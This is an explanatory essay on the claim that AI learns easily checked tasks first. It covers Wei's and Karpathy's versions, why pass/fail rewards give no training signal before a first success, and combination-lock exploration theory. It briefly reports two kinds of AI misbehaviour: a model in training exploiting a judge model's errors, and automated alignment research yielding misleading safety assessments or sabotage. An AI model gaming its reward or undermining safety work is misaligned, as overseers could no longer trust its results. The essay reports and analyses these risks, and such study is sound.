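# Reaching a first success: a missing condition in the claim that AI learns verifiable tasks first

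## What does the claim that verifiable tasks are learned first say?

The verifiability thesis is the claim that the easier a task is to check automatically, the sooner or more easily developers can train an artificial intelligence (AI) to do it. People in the field use it to explain why language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are so much better at writing software and solving competition mathematics than at planning a strategy or judging a piece of prose. The thesis spread in 2025, after a training method called reinforcement learning began to work well on problems with checkable answers. The main objection is that a check can only confirm a success, so something else has to produce the first one.

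### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learner has a *policy*, its current rule for producing attempts. A language model's policy is a probability distribution over everything it might write in response to a prompt. An *attempt* (or "rollout") is one complete try at the task, sampled from that distribution. Each attempt receives a numerical *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely. This repeats with the new policy. The learner's *prior* is everything it brings to a task before receiving any feedback on it. For a language model, that means its design, its experience with other tasks, and above all pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text.

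A *verifier*, or automatic check, is a program that takes an attempt and returns a verdict such as pass or fail. Zhou, Liu and colleagues credit training with verifiers for impressive advances in code and mathematics, but point out that it works only where someone can write rules for checking an answer. The usual substitute is a second language model that judges the answers, but this creates other problems, such as the model in training exploiting the judge's errors.

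Suppose the task is to write a program that must pass ten tests. A *sparse* reward is 1 if the program passes all ten and 0 otherwise. The blogger rosikand observes in *Desirable Ingredients of an RLVR algorithm* that a solution that fails on one edge case then gets the same reward as total nonsense. A *dense* reward also gives credit for partial progress, say a tenth of a point for each test passed.

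The *success rate*, *p*, is the probability that one attempt by the current policy passes the check. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes. If the attempts are independent, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A hundred attempts then give a 63% chance of at least one success if *p* is 1%, but only about a one in ten thousand chance if *p* is one in a million. The success rate depends on the learner as well as the task, so one model can have almost no chance of passing the same ten tests that its successor passes routinely.

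In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim separates two situations that "verifiable" covers. In the first, the problem people want to solve comes with a check, as when a coding task includes its own tests. In the second, as in competition mathematics, a final answer is hard to check without the answer key, so developers train a policy on old problems that have keys and hope it will carry over to new ones. Kim treats both as search, in the first case for a solution that passes and in the second for a policy whose solutions pass. For a single open problem with a pass/fail check, the first success solves it, whereas on a training set the first success is where learning from the check begins.

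### Wei's law

The best-known statement of the thesis is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a July 2025 blog post by Jason Wei, a researcher at Meta who earlier helped create OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Wei starts by observing that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a while to solve but moments to check. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence that would take years to test. People can also make tasks easier to check by doing work in advance. An answer key makes a mathematics answer trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests makes code nearly as easy to check.

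The law itself consists of two sentences. One makes the ease of training AI on a task "proportional to how verifiable the task is". The other predicts that all tasks "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". (On the index of Wei's blog, where the text now follows Wei's *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, "law" has become "rule".) Wei then spells out verifiability as five properties:

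1. Objective truth: people agree on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better.

Wei gives no unit for ease or verifiability, so "proportional" is loose, and it seems fair to read the sentence as "the more verifiable, the easier". More importantly, all five items on the list describe the task and its check, and none describes the learner.

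The fifth property is also the one that most real tests lack. Wei acknowledges that most benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, mark each answer as either right or wrong. He suggests that averaging these scores over many examples still gives a continuous reward. That works as long as the model gets some answers right, since otherwise the average is zero.

Wei explains the law by arguing that a good check maximises how much a neural network learns, because training can take many steps and each step carries a lot of signal. As evidence, he notes that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also remarks that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks. This weakens the evidence, because showing that AI learns easy-to-check tasks first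 requires comparing them with hard-to-check ones.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of unit size. Wei notes that this problem has all five properties. He does not mention that it is also easy to start. Eleven small hexagons fit into any large enough hexagon, so valid attempts are easy to find, and each slightly tighter packing earns a slightly better score. A problem with only a pass/fail check may have neither easy first successes nor scores that improve gradually.

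### Karpathy's version and its revision

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, reached a similar view from the history of computing. In *Verifiability*, a short post of November 2025, he argues that someone forecasting in the 1980s which jobs computers would take over should have asked whether a person could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with bookkeeping or typing. For neural networks, he argues, the most predictive question is whether the work is verifiable, because that determines how far an AI can "practice" it. The practice environment must be resettable, so that the AI can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make a great many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score any attempt.

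In Karpathy's account, tasks that can't be verified have to be learned in weaker ways. A model may generalise from what it learned elsewhere (he adds "fingers crossed"), or it may imitate human examples. He uses this contrast to explain why language models have a "jagged" profile, improving quickly at mathematics, code and puzzles, possibly past the best human experts, while lagging at creative and strategic work.

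Five months later, he amended this at Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026*, a gathering of founders and researchers on 20 April 2026. He was still puzzled by models' uneven ability. A leading model could restructure a codebase of 100,000 lines, yet it advised him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away when he wanted to wash his car. He now attributed this unevenness to some combination of whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it (Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026). Plenty of checkable tasks never enter training because no company sees much value in them. In his own post about the talk, Karpathy (2026) added that revenue shapes what the leading companies put into their training data, and that he was "still not 100% satisfied" with the explanation.

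Karpathy's example was chess, which OpenAI's GPT-4 played much better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. He attributes the improvement to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI added to pretraining. He was repeating something he had read online, so the anecdote is only limited evidence. If it is right, it fits a bit awkwardly with the original thesis, because the winner of a chess game was just as easy to verify for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 improved because it had seen more chess in training.

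*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which Karpathy had a language model write from the transcript of the same talk and his earlier posts, gives a spike in capability as roughly verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. The formula does not appear in the transcript, and it may count one cause twice, since economic value is presumably a large part of why a task gets attention. It is more useful as a reminder of what the 2025 version left out than as a model.

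Karpathy also said on stage that almost everything can become verifiable to some extent, even writing, if a panel of language models judges it. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, suggests that a task may look unverifiable today as much because of what current models can do as because of the task itself. On either view, verifiability is a matter of degree and can change over time, which makes it harder to sort tasks in advance.

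### Order, ease and eventual success

People who repeat the thesis can mean at least three things by it, and different evidence would count against each.

The claim can mean that AI masters checkable tasks before uncheckable ones. Wei appears to have put it this way in a talk to the Stanford AI Club in autumn 2025. One written summary, *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, says that easily verifiable tasks are "conquered first", and another, *AI in 2025*, says that they are automated first. Both also report his other rules of thumb, that progress is faster on digital tasks, on tasks that humans find easy and on tasks with abundant data. So the order holds, at most, when other things are equal. Without that condition the claim is false, because language models could already write fluent essays when they still got the number of letters in "strawberry" wrong, and counting letters is about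 as checkable as a task can be.

The more modest claim, about ease, is that of two otherwise similar tasks, the one with the better check takes less effort to train. Some evidence from software engineering supports this. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026) compared "time horizons", meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. The estimated horizon was around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on the general task suite of METR, an independent evaluator. The author had expected a factor of about four. The post suggests that part of the reason is that developers can train against a check, and the AI can then write tests and correct its own work during the task. But needing few new ideas is a second condition, separate from verifiability. A commenter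 on the Alignment Forum's copy of the post also thinks that the longest of these tasks go well mainly because they are easy to split up and delegate, which would mean that checking explains less of the result.

Wei's second sentence is about what AI will eventually solve and sets no deadline, so a defender can answer any unsolved case with "not yet" or "not possible". Whether the words "possible to solve" make the law empty is a serious but separate question. Elsewhere in the post, Wei does give a timeframe, predicting that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years". On his blog index, he compares the rule with P = NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and writes that the rule makes no claim about the time AI would need. In context he probably means computing time rather than calendar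 years, and if so, the forecast still stands.

The claim about order matters particularly to AI safety researchers because one hope for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, is that AI will do much of the research. If skills with automatic tests improve first, AI may speed up capabilities research, which makes systems more capable, well before it speeds up alignment research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts this for most areas of capabilities research, chiefly because their feedback is clearer. On a ten-point scale for quality of feedback, it gives alignment theory 1.38 and training efficiency 9.12, though these scores are one author's judgments after about a week's thought, blended with ratings from language models. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry more about errors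 than speed. They argue that because alignment involves many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", automating it could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that alignment could also lag because some of its tasks may offer no safe way to learn from outcomes. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is somewhat more hopeful because evaluation problems slow capabilities research too, which gives companies commercial reasons to work on them.

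### The missing condition

All of these forecasts treat the quality of feedback as something a task has or lacks. The objection is that a learner may get no useful feedback from a good check. For example, a computer can check guesses at a random twenty-character password objectively, quickly, in bulk and without noise, so the task has four of Wei's five properties. Yet a learner that starts with no knowledge of the password will fail every time, and even a million identical failures do not show how to change its policy. This is the *zero-reward barrier*, where every attempt fails and training gets no signal from the check. A faster or more reliable check does not remove it. So the thesis seems to need a second condition, *reachability*, which means that a first success must be likely within a stated budget of attempts, given the learner's prior and its method of search.

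Wei and Karpathy both leave room for this condition. The words "possible to solve" in Wei's law could cover it, and a truly continuous reward would often remove the barrier by crediting near misses. Wei nearly states the condition in his essay on the lessons of reinforcement learning, where he calls imitation useful "to bootstrap to nonzero pass rate initially", but the law does not state it. Karpathy's "efficient" requirement allows more attempts, which raises *k* but does not change *p*. He treats imitation and generalisation as fallbacks for tasks without a check, whereas the objector holds that checkable tasks also depend on them for the first success. Karpathy's chess story suggests this too, since recorded games in the pretraining data can raise a model's chance of playing well before it has earned any reward.

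## Why does an automatic check teach nothing until an attempt passes it?

Standard methods for training a language model on a pass/fail check multiply each attempt's influence on the model by a number that depends on the attempt's reward. When every attempt fails, that number is zero for all of them, so the model learns nothing from them. A short derivation of the update formula shows why.

### The update for a pass/fail reward

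Take a single task, and write π(*y*) for the probability that the current policy produces the attempt *y*. The check gives a reward *r*(*y*) of 1 if *y* passes and 0 if it fails. The success rate *p* is then the total probability of all the attempts that would pass:

*p* = Σ *r*(*y*) π(*y*)

Training on the check is meant to raise *p*. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several variants of this training all amount to raising the average of *p*, or of some increasing function of *p*, over the training questions.

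The gradient ∇*p* is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises *p* fastest. The rewards don't depend on the parameters, so only π changes:

∇*p* = Σ *r*(*y*) ∇π(*y*) = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*)

The second step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π. It turns the sum into an average over attempts drawn from the policy, which means a developer can estimate it by sampling *N* attempts:

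∇*p* ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *r*(*yᵢ*) ∇log π(*yᵢ*)

This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. The term ∇log π(*yᵢ*) is the direction that makes attempt *yᵢ* more likely. The sum multiplies each direction by 1 if the attempt passes and by 0 if it fails. If all *N* attempts fail, every term is zero and the update doesn't change the model.

When no sampled attempt passes, the estimated gradient is zero, but the true gradient generally is not, as long as the success probability *p* is above zero. The true gradient is still small when successes are rare, because it equals *p* times the average direction of the successful attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes to correct for this by dividing the sum of those directions by the number of successes instead of by the number of attempts, *N*. A lone success among a thousand attempts then moves the model about a thousand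 times as far as it would under REINFORCE. When no attempt succeeds, the method sets the update to zero because it cannot divide by zero.

### Comparing attempts within a group

Many developers train language models with a different method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model produces a group of attempts, often 8 or 16, and GRPO scores each one against the rest of its group. The score, called the *advantage*, is

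*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and it takes the place of the reward in the update.

If one attempt in a group of 16 passes, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the passing attempt gets an advantage of +3.75 and each failing attempt gets −0.25. The update makes the passing attempt much more likely and each failing attempt slightly less likely. One success is enough for a strong update. *ThinkPrior* (2026) proves that the squared advantages in such a group add up to the same total as in a group split evenly between passes and failures.

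If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, which makes the formula undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual convention of setting the advantages to zero. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 doesn't help, because the mean is then −1 as well. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) allows for either scoring and finds no learning signal from a group with identical rewards.

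A group in which every attempt passes gives no signal either. If attempts are independent, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is 1 − *p*^*N* − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Under GRPO, the model therefore stops learning from problems it almost always fails and from those it almost always passes, but it has already learned to solve the latter.

### How long the wait is

The chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average.

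| Success rate *p* | Chance that all 16 attempts fail | Average attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99998 | 1,000,000 |

The average is correct only if *p* stays the same during the wait. It does on a single task trained this way, because failures leave the policy unchanged, so the 900th attempt is no more likely to pass than the first. The actual wait varies widely by chance, and a learner needs about 3/*p* attempts to be 95% sure of a success. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), a success rate of one in a thousand means generating about 10 million tokens, on average, to get the first pass. At one in a million, it means 10 billion.

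Developers train on thousands of problems at once, and *p* differs from problem to problem. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on mathematics with groups of 16 attempts. Nearly 45% of the groups had no correct answer early in training, and about 35% still had none at the end. The decline shows that learning from some problems can shorten the wait for a first success on others, since the model uses the same parameters for all of them. The formula does not predict how far this transfer extends, so it has to be measured.

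*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and a model's relative performance across training checkpoints. The two would be correlated even if failed groups did not hold training back, because a model that fails more problems completely is almost by definition a worse model.

There is also evidence that a first success is sometimes not enough. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) looked at problems on which models improved slowly under GRPO with groups of eight. These problems produced fewer usable groups, an average of 2.14 per training run against 3.13 for problems the models learned normally. But each produced a usable group in at least one of the five runs, and 22% had at least as many as the average learnable problem, so something other than a lack of successes must have slowed learning on that 22%.

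### A run that never scored

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account, describes a first serious training run that hit this barrier. The reward was an exact pass/fail check, and it stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because every attempt in every group failed. Verma then gave up on the task. Verma blames the failure on a task far beyond what the base model could do even occasionally, with no easier problems to start from. The reward began to rise when Verma switched to an easier task and increased the difficulty gradually.

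This is one run by one practitioner, and Verma summarizes it without naming the model or the task. Still, we can get some idea of how hard the task was for the model. Even if each step had sampled only 16 attempts, the run would have produced 2,496 failures in a row. A model that succeeded on one attempt in a thousand would fail that many times in a row only about 8% of the time.

Two of Verma's other runs complicate the diagnosis. In one, a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and the first version failed because a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of answers were cut off, and the reward climbed to 2.96 out of roughly 3. The model had been able to solve the puzzle from early on, but the token limit had kept its success rate at zero. A flat reward is therefore weak evidence that a task is too hard until someone has checked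 for faults like this.

The other run trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics. About 70% of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss, and Verma had already drafted the order to stop it. But in the remaining steps, the mean reward was 0.48 and the model learned steadily. So a run can make progress even if every attempt fails in most of its steps, as long as some groups of attempts contain a success.

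### Averaging over many problems

The formulas above also imply that averaging pass/fail results over many examples, which is Wei's idea, gets no training signal from problems the model never passes. With 100 problems, training tries to raise the average of their success rates, and the gradient of that average is the average of the 100 individual gradients. If the model sometimes passes 30 of the problems and never passes the other 70, the estimated gradient comes entirely from the 30, and the 70 only increase the number the sum is divided by.

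The average is still useful for comparing models, because a model that scores 31% is probably better than one that scores 30%. But it doesn't rank different solutions to the same problem, so a developer can't use it to find which of sixteen failed proofs came closest. When the model passes nothing, the average for every nearby version of the model is also zero, or too close to zero to detect the difference in a feasible number of attempts.

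### The information in one verdict

Information theory gives an upper limit on what any learner could get from a verdict, whatever its training method. The information in an outcome, measured in bits, depends on how surprising the outcome is. For a pass/fail verdict, the average is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The average information from a pass/fail check is largest, at exactly 1 bit, when the model passes half the time. At *p* = 0.001, it is about 0.011 bits. Most of that comes from the rare passes, which provide about 10 bits each. Each failure provides only about 0.0014 bits, because failure was already expected.

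Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, compares how much a model learns from a verdict and from a given answer, measured in *bits per sample*. Suppose an untrained model has to complete "The sky is". In pretraining, the text supplies the next word, "blue", and the less likely the model thought that word was, the more it learns. A model learning from verdicts might try "halcyon" and find out that it is wrong, then do the same with "serendipity", and so on through a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens. Patel adds that training at low pass rates is erratic, because a batch contains either almost no information or a sudden spike of it.

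The philosopher Toby Ord had made a related argument about the amount of computing that training requires in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Ord estimates that a model gets about 3 bits of information per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, it gets at most 1 bit per attempt, and an attempt may take more than 10,000 tokens, or perhaps a million on long tasks. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 compared with pretraining.

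Those figures assume a model that passes half the time, which is when a verdict carries the most information. With attempts of 10,000 tokens, pretraining provides about 30,000 times as much information per token by Ord's numbers. If the success rate is 0.001 instead, the factor is about 2.6 million. Ord mentions in a footnote that success rates near 0% or 100% widen the gap, but the essay is mainly about the length of attempts. The two effects multiply, because longer attempts use more tokens per verdict and rarer successes reduce the average information in each verdict.

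Ord describes these as limits on what a model could learn, and grants that a bit about whether a task succeeded may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a hasty online comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a July blog post whose author at first agreed with Ord, is the most developed reply on this point. Reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand steps. The author suggests this happens because the few bits all concern the task, while most of what pretraining offers is irrelevant to it, but calls this explanation speculative and doesn't measure how much of pretraining's information is relevant.

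Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* offers some indirect support for the idea that a few bits are enough. The company trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, so at one bit per attempt the verdicts could supply at most 320,000 bits. Training a small add-on of 3 million parameters worked just as well as training all of the model's roughly 8 billion. We would expect this if the model had little to absorb and already had most of the necessary ability, though other explanations are possible.

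The reply's author accepts the zero-reward barrier and agrees with Patel that a model must first reach a reasonable pass rate by other means. The author describes one such means, "mid-training", which is an extra phase of pretraining on material that resembles the target task. The author disagrees with Ord about how useful a verdict is once the model sometimes succeeds.

### Is the signal really zero?

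With GRPO, or with REINFORCE and a 0/1 reward, a batch in which every attempt fails gives a learning signal of exactly zero. Some other learners could in principle still learn from that batch, because even an expected failure carries a little information.

If a developer scores failures as −1 and passes as 0, without subtracting a group mean, each failed attempt makes the model less likely to repeat it. Averaged over all possible attempts, this gives the same gradient as rewarding successes, because ∇log π(*y*) averages to zero under the policy. But a real batch contains only a few of the possible failures, so the direction of the update depends almost entirely on which ones were sampled. If a million passwords are equally likely, ruling out 16 of them only raises the chance of each remaining one from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 999,984. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* could have kept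 a similar update for batches without a success, but left it out because the simpler version worked better.

Penalising a failed attempt also raises the probability of other attempts. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves that a single negative update on one token shifts probability among the alternatives towards those that were already more likely, unless all were equally likely. If the model's second most likely token is also wrong, penalising the most likely one raises the probability of that second mistake.

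This can work very well when the second choice is right. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems using only the models' wrong answers. One of them, Qwen3-4B, reached 94.0% on the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, compared with 93.9% under GRPO. This is consistent with the objection, even though the model was never rewarded for a correct answer, because it could already solve 94.5% of these problems in its built-in "thinking" mode, which the researchers had switched off. Training could therefore shift probability from wrong answers to correct ones that the model already had. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method refines existing knowledge and does not introduce entirely new behaviour.

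Feng and colleagues penalised confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones, so that GRPO could learn from groups in which every attempt fails. The failed attempts then get different scores, which GRPO can compare. Their method beat ordinary GRPO on MATH with two models, mostly on the harder problems. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) later added the method to a different training setup with two smaller models and found results close to the GRPO baseline, so the gain may depend on the setup. The differences between the scores come from the model's own confidence, and the check still shows only that every attempt failed.

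Some training objectives also contain terms that don't depend on the check. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a common one, the KL penalty. It grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This term can still change the parameters when the reward vanishes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) demonstrated this with 190 problems that a small mathematics model had either always passed or always failed in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates. The penalty pulls the model back towards the reference, whether or not that helps with the task. If a run has had no success, the model may still be identical to the reference, and then the penalty has no effect.

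An entropy bonus keeps the model trying new approaches by rewarding it for spreading its probability more evenly. This might raise the success rate if the model had settled on one wrong approach. But the bonus applies equally to promising and hopeless alternatives, and the hopeless ones outnumber the promising ones by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

The most important exception is information that arrives alongside the verdict. A program that fails its tests may also return an error message with the line number and the name of an undefined variable, which gives far more information than the fraction of a bit in the word "fail". Only the reward enters the policy-gradient formula, not this message. The model can still use the message if it appears during the attempt, as it does for coding agents that run their own code and try again. That can make the attempt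 more likely to pass eventually, but if it never does, the update is still zero.

People seem to learn a great deal from what they observe during an attempt, even if it fails. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur starting a second company, who learned much more from her first than whether it succeeded. Patel finds it unclear what the equivalent in machine learning would be. A learner that could update on its observations in this way could begin to improve before its first success.

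## What do combination-lock problems prove about search?

In reinforcement learning theory, a combination lock is a model problem in which only one long sequence of choices earns any reward. Theorists like it because it is simple enough for them to work out exactly how many attempts a learner needs before its first success. That number depends heavily on what the learner can observe during failed attempts.

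### Twenty steps with two actions each

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes the lock as a chain of *H* steps. At each step the learner chooses between a good action, which takes it to the next position, and a bad action, which ends the attempt. The learner doesn't know in advance which action is good at which position, and it earns a reward only if it picks the good action at all *H* steps. Checking an attempt is trivial, since a program only has to test whether the learner reached the end.

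Suppose *H* is 20. A learner that guesses blindly succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, so it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average.

Now suppose the learner can see its position and remembers which action ended each attempt. If going left ended an attempt at position 7, going right must be the good action there, and the learner never has to make that mistake again. There are 20 positions with one bad action each, so it fails at most 20 times, and about 10 times on average. With *A* actions at each of *H* positions, it fails at most (*A* − 1) × *H* times, while there are *A*^*H* possible sequences.

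Both learners face the same check and get a reward of zero for every failed attempt. The learner with a memory does better because it also uses the position where each attempt ended. An attempt that ends at the first position rules out half of all the sequences, or 524,288.

### Why random exploration fails

Many reinforcement learning systems use ε-greedy exploration, in which the learner usually takes the action that looks best so far but picks one at random with a small probability ε. Foster and Rakhlin explain that for one-step decisions, such as choosing a treatment for each new patient, this method is only somewhat slower than better ones. But in the lock, it needs on the order of 2^*H* attempts.

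Before the first reward, no action looks better than any other. If the learner breaks ties at random, it is guessing blindly. If it breaks them with a fixed default action, it can do far worse. If the default is wrong at 10 of the 20 positions and ε is 0.1, the learner has to deviate at those 10 positions and nowhere else, which happens about once in 17 trillion attempts.

Planned exploration succeeds because it takes account of what the learner has already tried. One common principle is optimism, where the learner assumes that any action it knows little about might lead to a large reward, and so deliberately tries it. In the lock, this sends the learner back along the steps it knows to the first position where it still has something to test. Foster and Rakhlin prove that with suitable methods of this kind, the number of attempts needed grows only as a fixed power of the number of positions,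 actions and steps, rather than exponentially. These methods need more than 20 failures because they work on many problems and don't assume that they are facing a lock.

The lock goes back to an argument in Whitehead (1991), which analysed Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each action in each situation, on tasks with a reward only at the goal. If all the scores start at zero, they stay there until the learner first reaches the goal, so it moves at random until then. Whitehead proved that this takes exponentially long when random moves lead away from the goal more often than towards it. A small excess is enough. If 51% of the moves that change the distance to the goal lead away from it, and the farthest point is 100 steps away, the exponential factor in Whitehead's bound is about 55. At 55%, it is about 500 million. Whitehead expected many real tasks to be like this, because a robot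 that builds an engine by fitting parts together at random will mostly make things worse.

Whitehead's learner could see where it was but made no use of this before the first reward. Koenig and Simmons replied in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (1993) that the same algorithms become tractable after a simple change to the task or the starting scores. A follow-up, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement Learning*, specifies the change to the task as a small penalty for every action. The penalty contains no information about where the goal is, but it lowers the scores of actions the learner has already tried, so the learner tries new ones instead of repeating the same ones.

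General guarantees followed in a 1998 paper by Kearns and Singh and a 2001 paper by Brafman and Tennenholtz, both listed in a short history on a blog, *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*. Brafman and Tennenholtz got the same result as Kearns and Singh by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the rewards observed so far.

Kakade's *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003) applies the argument to policy gradients, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE and GRPO. It uses a chain, adapted from earlier work by Thrun, in which most actions lead away from the goal. Under a random policy, the wait for the first non-zero gradient estimate grows exponentially with the chain's length. Kakade points out that the zero estimates before then are fairly accurate about the gradient's size but don't give the learner a direction.

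Elsewhere in the thesis, Kakade uses a chain in which every wrong action sends the learner back to the start, which is effectively a combination lock. The chain is used to establish a lower bound on how much experience even the best learner needs. That learner may have to try every action at every position, so the visible lock requires some search, though not much. Kakade relates this bound to Koenig and Simmons's.

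### When the learner can't see its position

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a lock that hides the learner's position, a design they credit to papers from 2016 and 2020. The learner starts on a good track. At each step, the right action keeps it there, and any other action moves it to a bad track for the rest of the attempt. Both tracks run to the last step and look identical until then. Only the end of the good track gives a reward.

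To have an even chance of opening this lock, any algorithm needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Each failure rules out only the sequence the learner tried, because a sequence with 19 right choices out of 20 produces exactly the same experience as one with none. With 20 two-way choices, even a learner that remembers every attempt and never repeats one needs 524,288 attempts for an even chance of success. Memory and planning cut the number of attempts for the visible lock from a million to about ten, but here they only roughly halve it.

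A language model that writes a long answer without tools can be in a similar situation. It sees the problem and its own earlier words, but nothing shows whether a step was right unless the model can judge that for itself. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) uses a combination lock to compare an agent that sees its current position with one that sees only the starting point and its own past actions.

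Seeing the position isn't always enough either, because the learner also has to recognise it. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) discusses locks with "rich observations", in which each position has an enormous number of possible appearances. Optimism solves the ordinary visible lock easily, but it depends on noticing that a situation has come up before. In the rich version, almost everything the learner sees is new, so it can't tell when it has left the right path. Ordinary trial and error becomes feasible again if the learner's prior knowledge gives it a reasonably small set of candidate rules for recognising positions, including the correct one.

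At the other extreme, a faint hint can be enough to open a hidden lock. Suppose a light comes on 55% of the time after a step on the good track and 45% of the time after a step on the bad track. A single flash is weak evidence, but if the learner repeats the same opening moves 900 times and counts the flashes, it can identify the right action with an error rate of about 0.1%. Doing this for each of the 20 steps takes about 18,000 attempts and finds the whole combination about 97% of the time.

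Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the observations distinguish the hidden states at all, the number of attempts grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with the faintness of the hint. They also prove that some dependence on faintness is unavoidable. However, the method that achieves this number of attempts can need an infeasible amount of computing to decide what to try next.

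### Checkpoints and easier locks

How often the learner gets a hint also matters. Suppose it finds out after every *m* steps whether it is still on the good track. It can then solve the first *m* steps as a small lock, repeat the solution and go on to the next *m*. For 20 two-way choices, it fails at most (20/*m*) × (2^*m* − 1) times.

| Steps between checkpoints | Most failures before the first success |
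|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 5 | 124 |
| 10 | 2,046 |
| 20 (final check only) | 1,048,575 |

The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the distance between checkpoints, but only in proportion to the number of checkpoints. So a single checkpoint halfway through removes 99.8% of the worst-case failures, while moving from a checkpoint every two steps to one at every step makes little difference. Liu and colleagues prove a matching result for hints that take *m* steps to arrive. Some problems then require a number of attempts exponential in *m*, whatever the method. A dense reward therefore helps to the extent that its partial credit breaks one long search into several short ones.

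Whitehead had found something similar with a critic who watches the learner and comments on its latest action. The search time then grows at most in proportion to the number of possible situations, even if the critic comments only occasionally. If the learner can also undo a bad move or start again after criticism, the search time depends on the length of the solution instead of the number of situations.

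Partial credit can also lead a learner away from the best policy. In one of Kakade's examples, a learner moves between two states and gets a modest reward for staying in one and a larger reward for staying in the other. It starts with a policy that keeps it mostly in the lower-reward state, so it mostly learns to stay there. As a result, it visits the better state less and less, and its performance stalls on a long plateau even though reward is plentiful.

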